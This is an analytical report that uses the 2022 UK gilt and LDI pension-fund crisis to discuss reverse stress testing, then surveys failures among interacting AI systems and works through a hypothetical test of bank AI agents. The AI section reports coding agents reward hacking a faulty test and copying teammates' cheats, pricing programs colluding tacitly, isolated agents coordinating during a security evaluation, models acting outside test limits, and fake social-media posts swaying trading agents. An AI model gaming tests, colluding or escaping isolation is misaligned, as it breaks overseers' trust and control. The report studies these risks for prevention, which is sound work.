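Cunliffe (2022) told Parliament that the warnings on 26 September implied extra sales of at least £50 billion, in a market where about £12 billion of long-dated gilts normally traded each day. By the next evening, managers were saying that several funds would soon owe more than they owned. The banks that had lent to them would then have taken the funds' gilts and probably sold them too.

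The Bank would have preferred to lend, but Andrew Hauser, another Bank official, explains in *Thirteen days in October* (2022) that the funds needed less debt and had too little collateral left to borrow against. The Bank therefore offered to buy up to £5 billion of gilts a day for 13 days, or £65 billion in total. It was selective about price, and by 5 October it had bought only £3.7 billion of the £10.4 billion investors had offered to sell.

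Sales picked up near the deadline, when managers knew how much money the schemes would provide. Three-quarters of the purchases came in the final week. The Bank bought £19.3 billion of gilts in total, £12.1 billion of them conventional and £7.2 billion index-linked, according to the second letter (Cunliffe, 2022).

Estimates of how much the investors sold depend on which investors are counted. Henning, Jurkatis and colleagues (2023), in *Lifting the lid on a liquidity crisis*, put net sales by LDI funds and pension schemes at about £37 billion over the whole period. Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker (2024), in *Fire sales of safe assets*, counted only LDI funds and found £25.3 billion. The selling was also very concentrated. Among pension schemes, insurers and LDI managers, Pinter found that three firms accounted for more than 70% of sales to the main dealers.

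### The breaking point of one fund

A reverse stress test of an LDI fund could start from the point where its net assets reach zero. A bond's duration is roughly the percentage by which its price falls when its yield rises by one percentage point. If a fund holds gilts worth k times its net assets, with a duration of D years, a rise of y in yields costs it about k × D × y of those net assets. The fund is worthless when this product equals 1, so

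y = 1 / (k × D).

With k = 3 and D = 20, y is 1/60, or about 1.67 percentage points.

This slightly overstates the danger, because a bond loses less on each further rise in its yield, a property called convexity. The exact answer depends on the bond, and the last column assumes one that makes a single payment in 20 years.

| Gilts as a multiple of net assets | Breaking rise, ignoring convexity | Breaking rise for a single payment in 20 years |
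|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.50 points | 3.47 points |
| 3 | 1.67 points | 2.03 points |
| 4 | 1.25 points | 1.44 points |

The managers' warning on 27 September came after yields had risen about 1.3 points, which is consistent with a fund near the bottom of the table. A backward search from the right failure would have been easy, because any manager could have done this calculation in 2021 without a theory of what might move yields.

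Trustees who searched for the most likely route to their scheme's insolvency would have arrived at falling yields, but the 2022 crisis came from rising yields. Rising yields left most schemes better funded, because the cost of future pensions fell faster than the value of their assets. Hauser cites an index of UK schemes whose liabilities fell by 36% between the end of 2021 and the end of September 2022, while their assets fell by 20%. Trustees would have had to ask how a scheme could run out of cash while its funding improved.

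### What the Bank had tested in 2018

In 2018 the Bank of England assessed the risks from borrowing outside the banking system. It tested whether 103 pension funds, insurers, investment funds and hedge funds could meet margin calls on their interest-rate derivatives if rates jumped by 25, 50 or 100 basis points. In the 100-point case, the calls came to about £16 billion, and the firms were £1.43 billion short. The Bank concluded that there appeared to be "no major systemic vulnerability" from such calls.

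That estimate was about right for derivatives. Henning and colleagues estimate that LDI and pension funds faced about £66 billion of calls between the mini-budget and the Bank's announcement, which implies about £13 billion on derivatives. The match is partly luck, because the two estimates cover different groups of firms. The other 80% of the calls, about £53 billion, came from repo, which the 2018 test had left out.

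The same 2018 report shows that the Bank knew pension funds were using repo to borrow against gilts and buy more gilts. It listed calls for repo collateral among the demands the Bank had not tested, and warned that firms short of cash might be forced into fire sales. Cunliffe later confirmed to MPs that the Bank had not run stress tests on LDI funds themselves, according to Pensions Expert's *BoE acted to prevent a gilt market fire sale MPs told*.

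In the 2018 report, the Bank assumed that firms would take no action to protect themselves, such as closing out their derivatives, and called this assumption "very conservative". It probably was conservative for a single firm, but not for many funds that held the same gilts and would protect themselves by selling them.

At least one warning came from outside finance. In 2017 the clothing retailer Next told the Bank's agents, who gather reports from businesses, that higher interest rates could leave LDI funds short of cash and force them to sell assets. According to Cunliffe, Next's contact thought the risk was relatively low.

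### What the sum leaves out

The formula does not account for how long the rise takes. A rise of 1.67 points over a year gives the schemes many chances to add money, but the rise in September took four trading days. Pooled funds typically gave clients a week to pay in, and sometimes two. A client who received a request on Friday 23 September and paid a week later would have been two days too late for a fund that had to start winding up on Wednesday 28 September.

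The fund also gets into trouble well before the breaking point. In the example above, a rise of one percentage point in yields cuts the value of its gilts from £300 million to £240 million. The fund still owes £200 million, so its net assets fall to £40 million and its gilts are now worth six times that. To get back to three times, it must either raise £40 million from its clients or sell £120 million of gilts. It therefore has to sell £3 of gilts for every £1 that clients fail to send in time.

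Pinter and colleagues found that this delay mattered. Pooled funds sold about 13 percentage points more of their gilts than single-client funds, after allowing for other differences. A pooled fund typically had more than 20 schemes as clients, and each could hope that the others would pay. Together the schemes had plenty of assets, but the lenders could claim only what was inside the funds. Dutch pension funds, which rely less on pooled funds, had raised cash quickly when rates rose sharply that spring, according to the BIS, an institution that serves central banks.

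The largest omission is the effect of the sales on prices. Pinter and colleagues estimated this effect by comparing gilts with similar repayment dates, some of which LDI funds had held in much larger amounts than others. News about the government's finances should have affected these gilts almost equally, but the ones the funds held more of fell further. From that gap, the researchers calculated that forced selling caused at least half of the fall in long-dated gilt prices in the days after the mini-budget.

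That effect is surprisingly large, because Henning and colleagues estimate net sales before the Bank stepped in at only about £6 billion, half a normal day's trading. If both estimates are roughly right, fear of further sales probably caused much of the fall in prices. A dealer who expects £50 billion of gilts to be sold will cut the price in advance. Many hedge funds had profited from the fall and so could have bought gilts, but they seem to have waited for prices to drop further. A model in which prices move only after a sale, and buyers turn up as usual, would miss both reactions.

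### Too unlikely, or missing its main cause

Suppose an LDI manager had taken the figure of 1.67 points to a board in 2021. The board would have asked how likely such a rise was within a week. A rise that large would have needed nearly six days in a row, each as bad as the worst on record. The Bank had pointed out in 2018 that ten-year swap rates had not risen by even one point in a week since at least 1990. A board that followed the FSA's advice to keep the most likely routes to failure could reasonably have dropped this route.

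On this account, people could foresee the crisis but judged it too improbable to prepare for. Cunliffe defended the authorities on similar grounds, writing that other tests had also assumed a maximum rise in gilt yields of about 100 basis points over such a short time, and that the actual rise far exceeded historical moves. Next's contact had also judged the crisis improbable.

But the probability looked so low partly because the tests left out forced selling. If forced sales caused half of the 130-point rise, everything else caused about 65 points, which is roughly how far the 30-year yield had risen in March 2020, early in the pandemic. (Forced sales probably contributed to that rise too, so the comparison is rough.) A board looking for a precedent would have found none for a rise of 130 points in four days, but it would have found one for 65 points from less than three years earlier. It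 could then have asked what every LDI fund would do after a rise of that size.

Likewise, if selling doubles any initial rise in yields, the fund that breaks at 1.67 points needs an initial rise of only about 0.83. So the crisis came mainly from an unmodelled reaction, the selling, and leaving it out also made the scenario look too improbable to keep.

The crisis also arose partly from an unnoticed combination of conditions. Trustees knew how slowly they approved payments, managers knew how much the funds had borrowed, and lenders knew when they would demand collateral. Supervision was also divided. The Pensions Regulator oversaw the schemes, the FCA oversaw the managers, and the PRA oversaw the banks that lent to the funds, while most of the funds were based abroad.

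Next had described most of this mechanism five years earlier, so it is hard to call any of it unconceived. Economists have long known that people may hold back and wait for one another, even if perhaps nobody at the funds had thought that clients might do so. The crisis therefore gives sceptics little support for their stronger claim, that analysts could not have thought of the causes they miss.

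### How far to trust the verdict

This case looks more obvious now than it did in 2021. The example of a fund holding gilts worth three times its net assets is convenient because its breaking point is close to what happened. The average LDI fund held assets worth less than twice its net assets at the start of September 2022, so the same calculation for an average fund gives a breaking point of 2.5 percentage points, which would have looked safe.

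The evidence of what people knew has a similar problem. Next's warning is famous because it came true, and nobody has counted other companies' warnings that did not come true. The 2018 report listed several gaps besides repo, including firms outside the UK and unequal rises in short-term and long-term rates, but a reader who knows the outcome focuses on repo.

Even analysts who included the selling might have underestimated its effect on prices. Gilts are among the safest and most heavily traded assets in the UK, and in the 2010s their yields typically differed from a smooth curve by only about four basis points. Analysts who fitted a model to those years would probably have concluded that the market could easily absorb a few billion pounds of sales. The estimate that selling caused half the fall is based on data from the crisis itself, so they could not have used it beforehand.

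Still, a supervisor could have made a good start from a different failure, such as "dealers can no longer absorb sales of long-dated gilts". The supervisor would naturally ask next who might have to sell that much at once. On 22 September 2022, LDI and pension funds owed £205 billion through gilt repo, about 60% of all gilt repo borrowing by non-banks.

The Bank was already collecting the data. In *LASH Risk and Interest Rates*, Alfaro, Bahaj and colleagues (2024) later used regulatory records from 2019 onward to estimate how much cash each institution would need if rates rose. At the peak, a one-percentage-point rise would have required nearly all the liquid assets of the UK's pension funds and insurers. The institutions with the largest exposures before the crisis also sold the most gilts during it, which is good evidence that the measure would have identified the institutions likely to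 sell the most.

A backward search by the Bank could probably have found the danger if it had started from the market and followed the funds' reactions. A single fund's search would more likely have produced a correct number that the fund then ignored. Breeden similarly said after the crisis that firms must test themselves against the whole system and not just their "own atomistic actions".

### The 250-point standard and what followed

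In late 2022 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee asked regulators to ensure that LDI funds could still withstand a rise in gilt yields of around 300 to 400 basis points, as they could by then. In March 2023 it recommended a permanent minimum of about 250 basis points. *Bank staff paper* (2023) explains that about 170 of those points cover a five-day shock to the whole market, of a size expected once in a century. The other 80 cover the risks of a fund's own assets, so that it can keep operating while its clients send more money.

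By the formula above, a fund whose gilts have a duration of 20 years can survive a 250-basis-point rise in yields only if it holds no more than twice its net assets in gilts. The fund holding three times its net assets in gilts would have to borrow less or have other assets ready. The Committee also expects schemes to deliver collateral within five days, and a fund whose clients take longer has to withstand a larger shock.

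This is close to the resilience approach, because the fund has to survive the rise whatever causes it. The Committee also allowed for forced sales when it chose the number, which the earlier 100-point tests had not. If funds can meet calls without selling, the buffers should weaken the feedback as well as help each fund survive it. But the Committee still had to choose 250, and that choice rests heavily on the one crisis that had just happened.

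The Pensions Regulator (2024) reported issuing guidance on the standard in April 2023. A few months later, Breeden's verdict on the funds was "so far so good", according to Pensions Age's *Pension schemes must learn lessons from LDI crisis, says BofE*. The late 2025 Budget did not cause the kind of bond-market reaction that followed the mini-budget. That was good news for the funds, but it is little evidence about their buffers, which matter when yields jump.

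City AM's *Growing threats to UK financial stability* reports that the Bank was by then worried about a different group of borrowers, hedge funds that trade gilts with money borrowed through repo. The 250-point standard applies to LDI funds and does not limit hedge funds' borrowing, although the Bank had named hedge funds as large repo borrowers in 2018. A search that started from the outcome of too many forced sellers of gilts would have covered both groups.

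## What recent failures among interacting AI systems looked like

The retailer Next described the danger to LDI funds five years before the gilt crisis. Anyone can similarly check whether a failure among AI systems was unforeseen by looking for an earlier publication that described the mechanism. If there is one, somebody had thought of the mechanism, even if the people running the system didn't know about it. This is probably the fairest test of "unforeseen", because hindsight can't change a dated publication.

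But the test is too easy to pass if vague warnings count. A warning that "AI systems may interact in unexpected ways" covers every possible failure but doesn't help anyone prevent one. A publication should count only if an engineer could have used it to design a test for the failure.

### The 2025 list of multi-agent risks

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) has the best list of failures to check against. The report was written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems. It divides failures into three types according to the agents' goals. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where people don't want them to, as when competing sellers keep prices high.

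The report adds seven risk factors, such as selection pressures and destabilising dynamics, and lists 33 specific dangers in all. The loop at the payments company, where the fraud agent and the repair agent kept triggering each other, would come under "feedback loops".

Some entries are precise enough to pass the engineer's test. "Homogeneity and correlated failures" would lead an engineer to ask how many agents run on the same model. But "chaos" and "emergent goals" are so broad that almost any strange event would fit one of them. Hammond and colleagues also say that their risk factors may not be exhaustive. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which covers a hazard analysis method that starts by listing losses, makes a modest case for such lists. Writing one "cannot compel an analyst to be exhaustive", but it lets other people see what is missing and object.

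Researchers often call these failures emergent. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) defines emergent behaviour as behaviour of a whole system that arises from interaction and that nobody can deduce from the individual parts. Failures that are emergent in this sense can still be familiar. Traffic jams, for example, arise from how drivers react to one another, and commuters expect them.

### Investors who run from a sound fund

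Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, an ECB working paper from May 2026, put AI investors into a simplified mutual fund to see whether they would start a run. The fund has 50 investors, and 30 of them can either take out £1 now or stay for a later payment. (The currency is added here.) The fund has to sell £1.25 of assets for every £1 it pays out early, so each departure costs those who remain. If W investors leave, each one who stays receives

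2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W),

where θ is the strength of the economy, from 0 to 1.

At θ = 0.6, an investor who stays gets £1.20 if nobody leaves, £1 if 20 others leave and about 79p if 29 leave, so an investor should stay only if fewer than 20 others will leave. Whatever the others do, leaving is better below θ = 0.5 and staying is better above about 0.76. Between those values, everyone staying and everyone leaving are both stable outcomes, much like the two outcomes for the ten firms that held one asset.

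One set of investors were programs that used Q-learning, a form of trial and error. Each program kept a running estimate of what each choice paid, usually made the choice with the higher estimate, and sometimes tried the other. After each round, the new estimate was 90% of the old one plus 10% of the latest payment. After 500,000 rounds of training, the programs coordinated almost perfectly, all leaving when θ was below about 0.56 and all staying when it was higher.

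Then the researchers made the later payment risky. The fund earned its full return with probability θ and otherwise paid nothing to investors who had stayed. The average payment was the same as before, so the theory predicted no change. But the Q-learning investors learned to leave at almost every value of θ, including values at which staying was clearly better.

If θ is 0.8 and everyone stays, staying is worth £1.60 on average. Five defaults in a row would lower a program's estimate of that value to about 94p, below the £1 it gets for leaving. The chance of five in a row is 1 in 3,125, so it will very probably happen during a long training run. After that, the program stays only when it experiments, which it does less and less often. Psychologists and economists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and then avoided cold ones too.

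A program investing alone could learn the same bad habit, so only part of this is an interaction failure. But the others' departures make the habit harder to unlearn. Once the other 29 have left, staying at θ = 0.8 is worth only about £1.05, so a program that tries staying has little incentive to do it again.

The other investors were copies of a language model, DeepSeek's R1, which all received the same instructions. The risk of default barely affected them. They correctly calculated that, at θ = 0.6, staying stops paying when 20 others leave, but their predictions of how many would leave differed. Some copies predicted that everyone would settle on the better outcome and stayed, while others prepared for the worst and left, causing a partial run that was hard to predict. When each copy received its own slightly inaccurate reading of the economy, they were easier to predict, as they all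 adopted the same sort of rule and left if the reading fell below a cutoff.

Earlier publications had described nearly all the parts. Diamond and Dybvig explained in 1983 how fear of other people's withdrawals can cause a bank run, and Denrell and March named the hot stove effect in 2001. Yang showed in 2024 that two Q-learning programs could start an attack on a currency. In February 2025, Naked Capitalism reprinted a column by the economist Jon Danielsson, *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability*, which warned that hidden feedback between AI systems "may lead to runs, liquidity evaporation, and crises".

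A learning bias that empties a sound fund is best described as an unnoticed combination. The partial run among the language models is closer to an unmodelled reaction. Investors are known to predict one another's behaviour, but few people would have expected identical copies of a model to make different predictions.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested AI agents on programming problems. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a problem and a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents had instructions not to work around the tests and to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it wrote code to satisfy the faulty test anyway.

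The 17 experiments involved roughly 12,400 distinct agents, or 20,111 by Vaid's figure, which counts an agent again in each round. Most ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone.

In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, with each piece marked as accepted or rejected. Even in the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced most of the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents that worked alone but read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that didn't read it. The sentence was true and looked harmless, and whoever wrote it presumably didn't mean it as permission to cheat.

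Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison probably overstates the effect, because a problem that tempts one agent to cheat will also tempt its teammates. In a more controlled experiment, Vaid planted the records, and one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for the same model and from 9% to 86% for the older gpt-4.1.

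Rejecting cheats did not fully stop other agents from copying them. An AI reviewer that read the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw those cheats in the record also cheated. Agents could still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. Warnings from honest agents worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. When nothing in the record was marked as accepted, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but this number fell to 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

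The best-known result comes from Vaid's networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, and none of the code was marked as accepted. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that were always honest. Among the other agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. In the networks where honest agents stayed silent, cheating on one problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds.

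The 44% figure doesn't measure how contagious cheating is in general. About a third of the sessions used a second problem, and none of the other 3,055 agents in those sessions cheated, even though the planted agent did. An engineer who tested only that problem would have concluded that cheating doesn't spread.

Copies of the planted cheater's code can't explain most of the 11% cheating rate in the first round, because the cheater had at most six neighbours among 191 ordinary agents, or about 3%. Vaid tested two other explanations. Being in a large team made almost no difference. But when agents could see six honest teammates whose correct code had failed, 14% cheated, compared with none of those that saw an empty record. The agents may have inferred from these failures that honest work couldn't pass.

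Other researchers had already published on cheating that passes between agents, but only recently. In September 2026, Paglieri and colleagues described a case in which some agents in a research team cheated and others reported it, and in October, Hu and colleagues showed that agents copy cheats from teammates' code. Hammond and colleagues had listed "error propagation" in February 2025. The idea is much older in research on people. Asch published experiments in 1956 on how people go along with a group, and Cialdini and colleagues showed in 1990 that people drop more litter where others have littered.

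So the spread of cheating was mainly an unmodelled reaction. A developer who tests a coding agent by itself makes an extreme form of the fixed-reaction assumption, because the agent has no other agents to react to. The assumption would have done little harm with Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. But Hu and colleagues had found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models seems to depend on the set-up.

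### Failures that cascade through shared models

Many banks may run their AI agents on the same underlying model. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a theoretical study completed in August, Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee (2026) analyze how sharing a model affects a financial system. They argue that stability normally depends on failures being separate, so that the rest of the system can absorb one firm's mistake.

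Sharing an AI model can make it much more likely that many firms fail at once. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 firms each have a 1% chance of an AI failure on any day, independently of one another. The chance that ten or more fail on the same day is less than one in ten million. If they also share a model that fails on one day in 1,000, all 100 will fail together about once every three years. With 1,000 firms, it is even rarer for a tenth of them to fail on the same day from separate causes, but the shared model would still cause all of them to fail just as often. Nagaraj and Lee call this remaining risk a systemic floor.

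Failures can also pass from agent to agent, multiplying much as losses did in the model of 44 European banks. If each failed agent brings down more than one other on average, a single failure can spread through much of the system. Firms can slow the spread by separating their agents or by using agents different enough that one attack doesn't work on all of them. But according to Nagaraj and Lee, only preventing the shared failure or ending dependence on the shared model lowers the floor.

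*Cyber-Financial Contagion* (2026) models mathematically how the compromise of an AI supplier could spread through banks, so it can contain only the channels that its two researchers wrote in. Both channels had been public for years. The paper cites a 2019 Financial Stability Board report on dependence on cloud providers, and Hammond and colleagues identified the same kind of dependence on AI models in 2025. For a firm that doesn't know what its rivals use, a joint failure would be an unnoticed combination that it couldn't find by searching its own files.

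*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that more capable models behaved more alike in a simulated market. This made prices more accurate when their information was good, but when they all received the same false information, none of them corrected the error. A firm that upgrades to a better model can therefore improve its own decisions while making the market more fragile. The similarity among models that led to this failure had also been described before, in a paper the study cites, *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*.

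False information can also come from an attacker. In *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied trading systems in which one language model reads the news and passes its view to another that coordinates the decisions. Attackers who could only add plausible posts to a social media feed were able to influence the system. Sua and colleagues measured how far each agent's beliefs shifted as the effect spread, and found that some arrangements of agents dampened it. Two years earlier, in the Bank of England speech *Monsters in the deep*, Hall had asked whether a tiny change in market prices, accidental or malicious, could flip a trading program from "buy" to "strong sell". That warning was about prices and a single program, but an engineer could have built a test from it.

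### Prices that rise without an agreement

Pricing programs provide the longest record of failures among interacting AI systems. Firms collude tacitly when they keep prices high without agreeing to or even communicating. Suppose two shops each earn £10 a day at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns £15 that day, but then its rival cuts prices too, and both earn £6 a day for the next week. The first shop gains £5 on the first day but loses £28 over the following week, so it does better to keep its price high.

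Economists knew that human managers could collude long before anyone tested learning programs for it. In 2020 Calvano and colleagues showed that Q-learning programs, given only prices and profits, reliably learned to collude in a simulated market. Later studies found similar behaviour in auctions and securities trading. In 2024 Fish and colleagues reported that language models setting prices also colluded. The 2020 result was a specific and well-known warning of this, published four years earlier. A firm that tested its pricing program against a rival with fixed prices would still have missed the collusion, so this failure was an unmodelled reaction.

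The ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary of the mutual fund study, points out that Q-learning programs coordinate on an outcome that is good for all of them when they set prices, but on one that is bad for all of them in the fund. Knowing which algorithm a firm uses is therefore not enough to predict what a group of such programs will do.

Collusion also shows how much a reverse stress test depends on the failure it starts from. A test that starts from the firm's own failure would never lead to collusion, because collusion makes the firm more money. A competition authority could find it by starting from customers paying too much, which is a failure only for the customers.

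### Sorting the cases

All of these failures were experimental or theoretical. But in August 2026, an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that OpenAI agents had coordinated during a cybersecurity evaluation in July, even though they were supposed to be isolated from one another. Hammond and colleagues had warned in February 2025 that groups of agents might develop dangerous capabilities that no single agent has.

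| Failure | Closest earlier description | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning investors leave a sound fund | Runs (1983) and the hot stove effect (2001) | Unnoticed combination |
| Identical language models split over whether to leave | Runs with two stable outcomes (1983) | Unmodelled reaction |
| Agents copy an accepted cheat | Error propagation (2025), copied cheats (September and October 2026) | Unmodelled reaction |
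| Agents cheat after seeing honest work fail | Peers' results affect rule-following (August 2026) | Between an unmodelled reaction and an unconceived mechanism |
| Many firms fail with one shared model | Shared cloud providers (2019), shared AI models (2025) | Unnoticed combination |
| Pricing programs keep prices high | Tacit collusion by Q-learning programs (2020) | Unmodelled reaction |
| Agents meant to be isolated coordinate | Groups of agents combining (2025) | Unmodelled reaction |

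None of these is clearly a mechanism that no one had thought of before. The best candidate is the cheating that followed honest failures. The closest earlier work Vaid cites is an August 2026 paper by Okamoto and colleagues, which found that what happens to an agent's peers affects whether it follows a rule. An engineer designing a team of agents in 2025 is unlikely to have seen correct code by honest colleagues as a danger. In hindsight, the cheating looks like a reaction anyone might predict, since people also give up on rules that never seem to work.

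How to classify the July incident depends on how strictly one applies the engineer's test. The warning "Agents may combine" is specific enough to suggest checking whether isolated agents are really isolated, but no one at OpenAI could have learned from it where to look. If a warning that general counts, people had conceived of nearly everything in the table by early 2025, but if the test requires a description of the actual route, the July incident might move into the last category.

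### Why incidents carry more weight

The table is very weak evidence that failures among AI systems nearly always follow known mechanisms. Six of the seven failures come from studies, and researchers can plan a study only of something they have already thought of. Anand and colleagues, for example, chose a game that economists had built to explain runs, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. A literature made up of such studies would look much the same whether mechanisms nobody had thought of were common or rare.

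Planned experiments can still surprise researchers. The theory of the mutual fund predicted that default risk wouldn't matter, but it mattered a great deal for Q-learning investors. Researchers also didn't expect cheating to appear before any neighbour had cheated. They found both results by running real programs together and watching them, and probably wouldn't have found either with equations alone. These surprises should count for more than the results the researchers were looking for.

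Some projects try to observe AI systems without a particular failure in mind. BIS's *Project Logos* puts language-model agents into a simulated market on the grounds that AI deployed at scale may behave in ways that are "difficult to anticipate". But it still sets out to look for correlated behaviour and effects that amplify one another under stress, both of which were on the 2025 list.

Incidents are better evidence because nobody chose the mechanism in advance, but there are still very few. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, reports that evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute led to unauthorised activity by advanced models against outside systems. These events show that models can act outside the limits of a test, but they may not all be interaction failures, because a single agent can do this on its own.

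Suppose five independent incidents had all been of known kinds. If 45% of such failures came from mechanisms nobody had conceived of, there would be a 5% chance of seeing five known ones in a row. Ruling out a share as low as 5% with the same confidence would take about 60 incidents, all of known kinds. Nobody has a record like that for AI agents, and banks took centuries to build theirs.

Even a long record of incidents would have gaps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that audits of whole AI systems, including how they interact with people and with one another, are not yet common. Investigators also describe incidents in terms they already know, so someone using the 2025 list may file a case under "collusion" and miss what was new about it.

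People also mainly investigate the failures they notice. If the payments company had an outage, customers would call within minutes. If its fraud agent missed stolen payments, the company might attribute the losses to ordinary fraud, and nobody would write an incident report.

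## How a reverse stress test of interacting AI systems would be run

Analysts can start a reverse stress test without an incident report because they choose the failure themselves. The steps below follow the ones the FSA gave banks, except that when nobody can predict how an AI system will respond, the analysts run the system and observe what it does.

The example uses an invented country with ten banks of equal size, where customers' payments to one another are spread evenly across the banks. Each bank has a fraud filter that approves or refuses payments, an assistant that answers customers' questions, and a cash agent that sets how much money the bank pays out to other banks each hour. In the failure being tested, retail payments stop for two days.

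### Choosing the outcome

"Payments stop" is too vague a starting point for the search. The analysts could instead specify that for 48 hours, fewer than half of the payments people try to make reach the other bank. Counting from the customer's side matters because the central payment system could have perfect uptime even if a country's filters refused every payment.

The operator of the payment system can count the payments that reach it, and each bank knows how many it rejected before they got there. Only shops and customers know about abandoned purchases, so the analysts would have to estimate those.

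A supervisor should choose the outcome that the test starts from. A bank would naturally choose its own failure, and that test could miss a two-day stoppage because all ten banks might remain solvent. Stolen payments that the filters let through would need a separate test.

### Listing the services and the shared models

Each bank can list its own AI systems and what it allows them to do. In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 80% of the firms that answered in full used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Some 46% had agents that could act within set limits, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Where agents support decisions that people control, the analysts should ask how often staff overrule them, because an employee who approves every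 recommendation within two seconds adds little control.

Shared models are harder to list. A bank knows who sold it a fraud filter but may not know whose model the seller used, and the model's developer may not know which banks the seller supplies. Supervisors can combine the banks' answers, but most AI developers are outside their authority, as Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues point out in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2025). They wrote the report for an advisory committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's whole financial system. Suppose the supervisor finds that six of the ten banks use filters built on the same model.

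The list of AI systems in the test has to be limited, and it may leave out some that matter. Cecchetti and colleagues give the example of an AI failure in the energy grid or a telecom network that paralyses digital payments. Analysts working backward from stopped payments would reach the electricity supply in a step or two, but a financial supervisor probably has no list of the AI systems that run the grid.

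### Finding out how each system responds

The cash agents follow a short written policy, so the analysts can copy it down. If the payments coming into a bank stay more than 30% below forecast for an hour, its agent becomes cautious. It then pays out no more in any hour than the bank received in the hour before, and rejects the rest, because instant payments can't wait in a queue. The agent returns to normal after a full day in which every hour's receipts were within 30% of forecast. This policy is sensible for a single bank worried about running out of cash.

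Nobody can copy down the behaviour of the filters and assistants in this way, so the analysts have to sample it. They put a system in a realistic situation and record what it does, then repeat the test many times, because language models can give different answers to the same query. If a system does something harmful in 1% of runs, the analysts need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, or about 3,000 if it does so in 0.1% of runs.

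The number of situations grows even faster. If three systems can each be in ten states, there are 1,000 combinations, and running each combination 300 times takes 300,000 runs. The analysts should therefore run only the combinations that might lead to the failure.

In this example, the runs show that the assistants tell customers to try again when a filter refuses a payment, and the banks' logs show that nine in ten customers do. Thieves testing stolen card details also make repeated attempts, so the filters become stricter when they detect many repeats. With the current version of the shared model, every 10 repeated attempts lead to 5 further refusals. With the new version, which the developer plans to release next month, they lead to 15, because the filters also refuse some ordinary payments that resemble the repeats. To measure this, the analysts need the banks' instructions and traffic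 and the developer's unreleased model, and no single firm has all of these.

A test copy also leaves out much of the world. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) classify markets of AI agents by whether someone designed them or they emerged on their own, and by how freely they mix with the human economy. They expect a vast agent economy to emerge on its own and mix with the human one almost everywhere. The analysts' copy would instead be designed and sealed off from everyone else. It would leave out customers who read about the trouble online and rush to move their savings, unless the analysts added them.

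### Searching backward from stopped payments

If fewer than half of payments arrive, the central system is down, the filters are refusing payments, or the cash agents are holding money back. Operators already plan for an outage of the central system, so the analysts ask what would make several filters refuse most payments at once.

Let R be the number of refused attempts in a 20-minute round for every 100 new payments. The filters refuse 0.5 per 100 even when there are no repeats. Nine-tenths of refused attempts come back in the next round, and each repeat leads to b refusals. The number of refusals in the next round is therefore

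0.5 + 0.9 × b × R.

With the current version, b is 0.5 and refusals settle at about 0.9 per 100 new payments. If 0.9 × b is greater than 1, each refusal leads to more than one further refusal, and the total grows every round. The analysts are therefore looking for anything that could raise b above about 1.11. The new version, with b at 1.5, would do it. (In a country with hundreds of interacting systems, they would need the modellers' optimisation methods to find such thresholds.)

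A bank that tested the new version on last month's traffic would miss this. The recorded traffic contains about 0.8 repeats per 100 new payments no matter what the new filter does, so the bank would predict that refusals will rise from 0.9 to 1.7 per 100. It might well accept that increase in order to catch more thieves.

Suppose all six banks install the new version at 6 a.m. By 11 a.m. they complete only about 30 of every 100 new payments. Across all ten banks, payments over the last hour are 32% below normal.

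Engineers would notice and restore the old version at noon. Refusals would then fall by about half each round, and the filters would be nearly back to normal by 3 p.m. The filters could therefore cause a lost day of shopping but not a two-day stoppage, so the analysts have to keep looking for something that would keep payments low after the filters recover.

The cash agents would. At 11 a.m. all ten became cautious, and each now pays out no more than its bank received in the previous hour. Every payment out of one bank is a payment into another, so the total that the ten banks pay one another can fall from one hour to the next but can't rise.

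Few people pay for anything that night, and in the quietest hour total payments drop to 2% of a busy hour's. They are still at most 2% at nine the next morning and at noon. Since receipts stay far below forecast, no agent returns to normal, and the stoppage continues until somebody intervenes.

Whether the cash agents become cautious depends on how many banks share the model. If only three did, payments across the country would fall by at most 30%, even if the three banks' filters refused everything, and that is not enough to make the agents cautious. With four, payments could fall by up to 40%, which is enough. No bank could tell from its own files whether more than three banks shared the model.

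### Checking plausibility and choosing remedies

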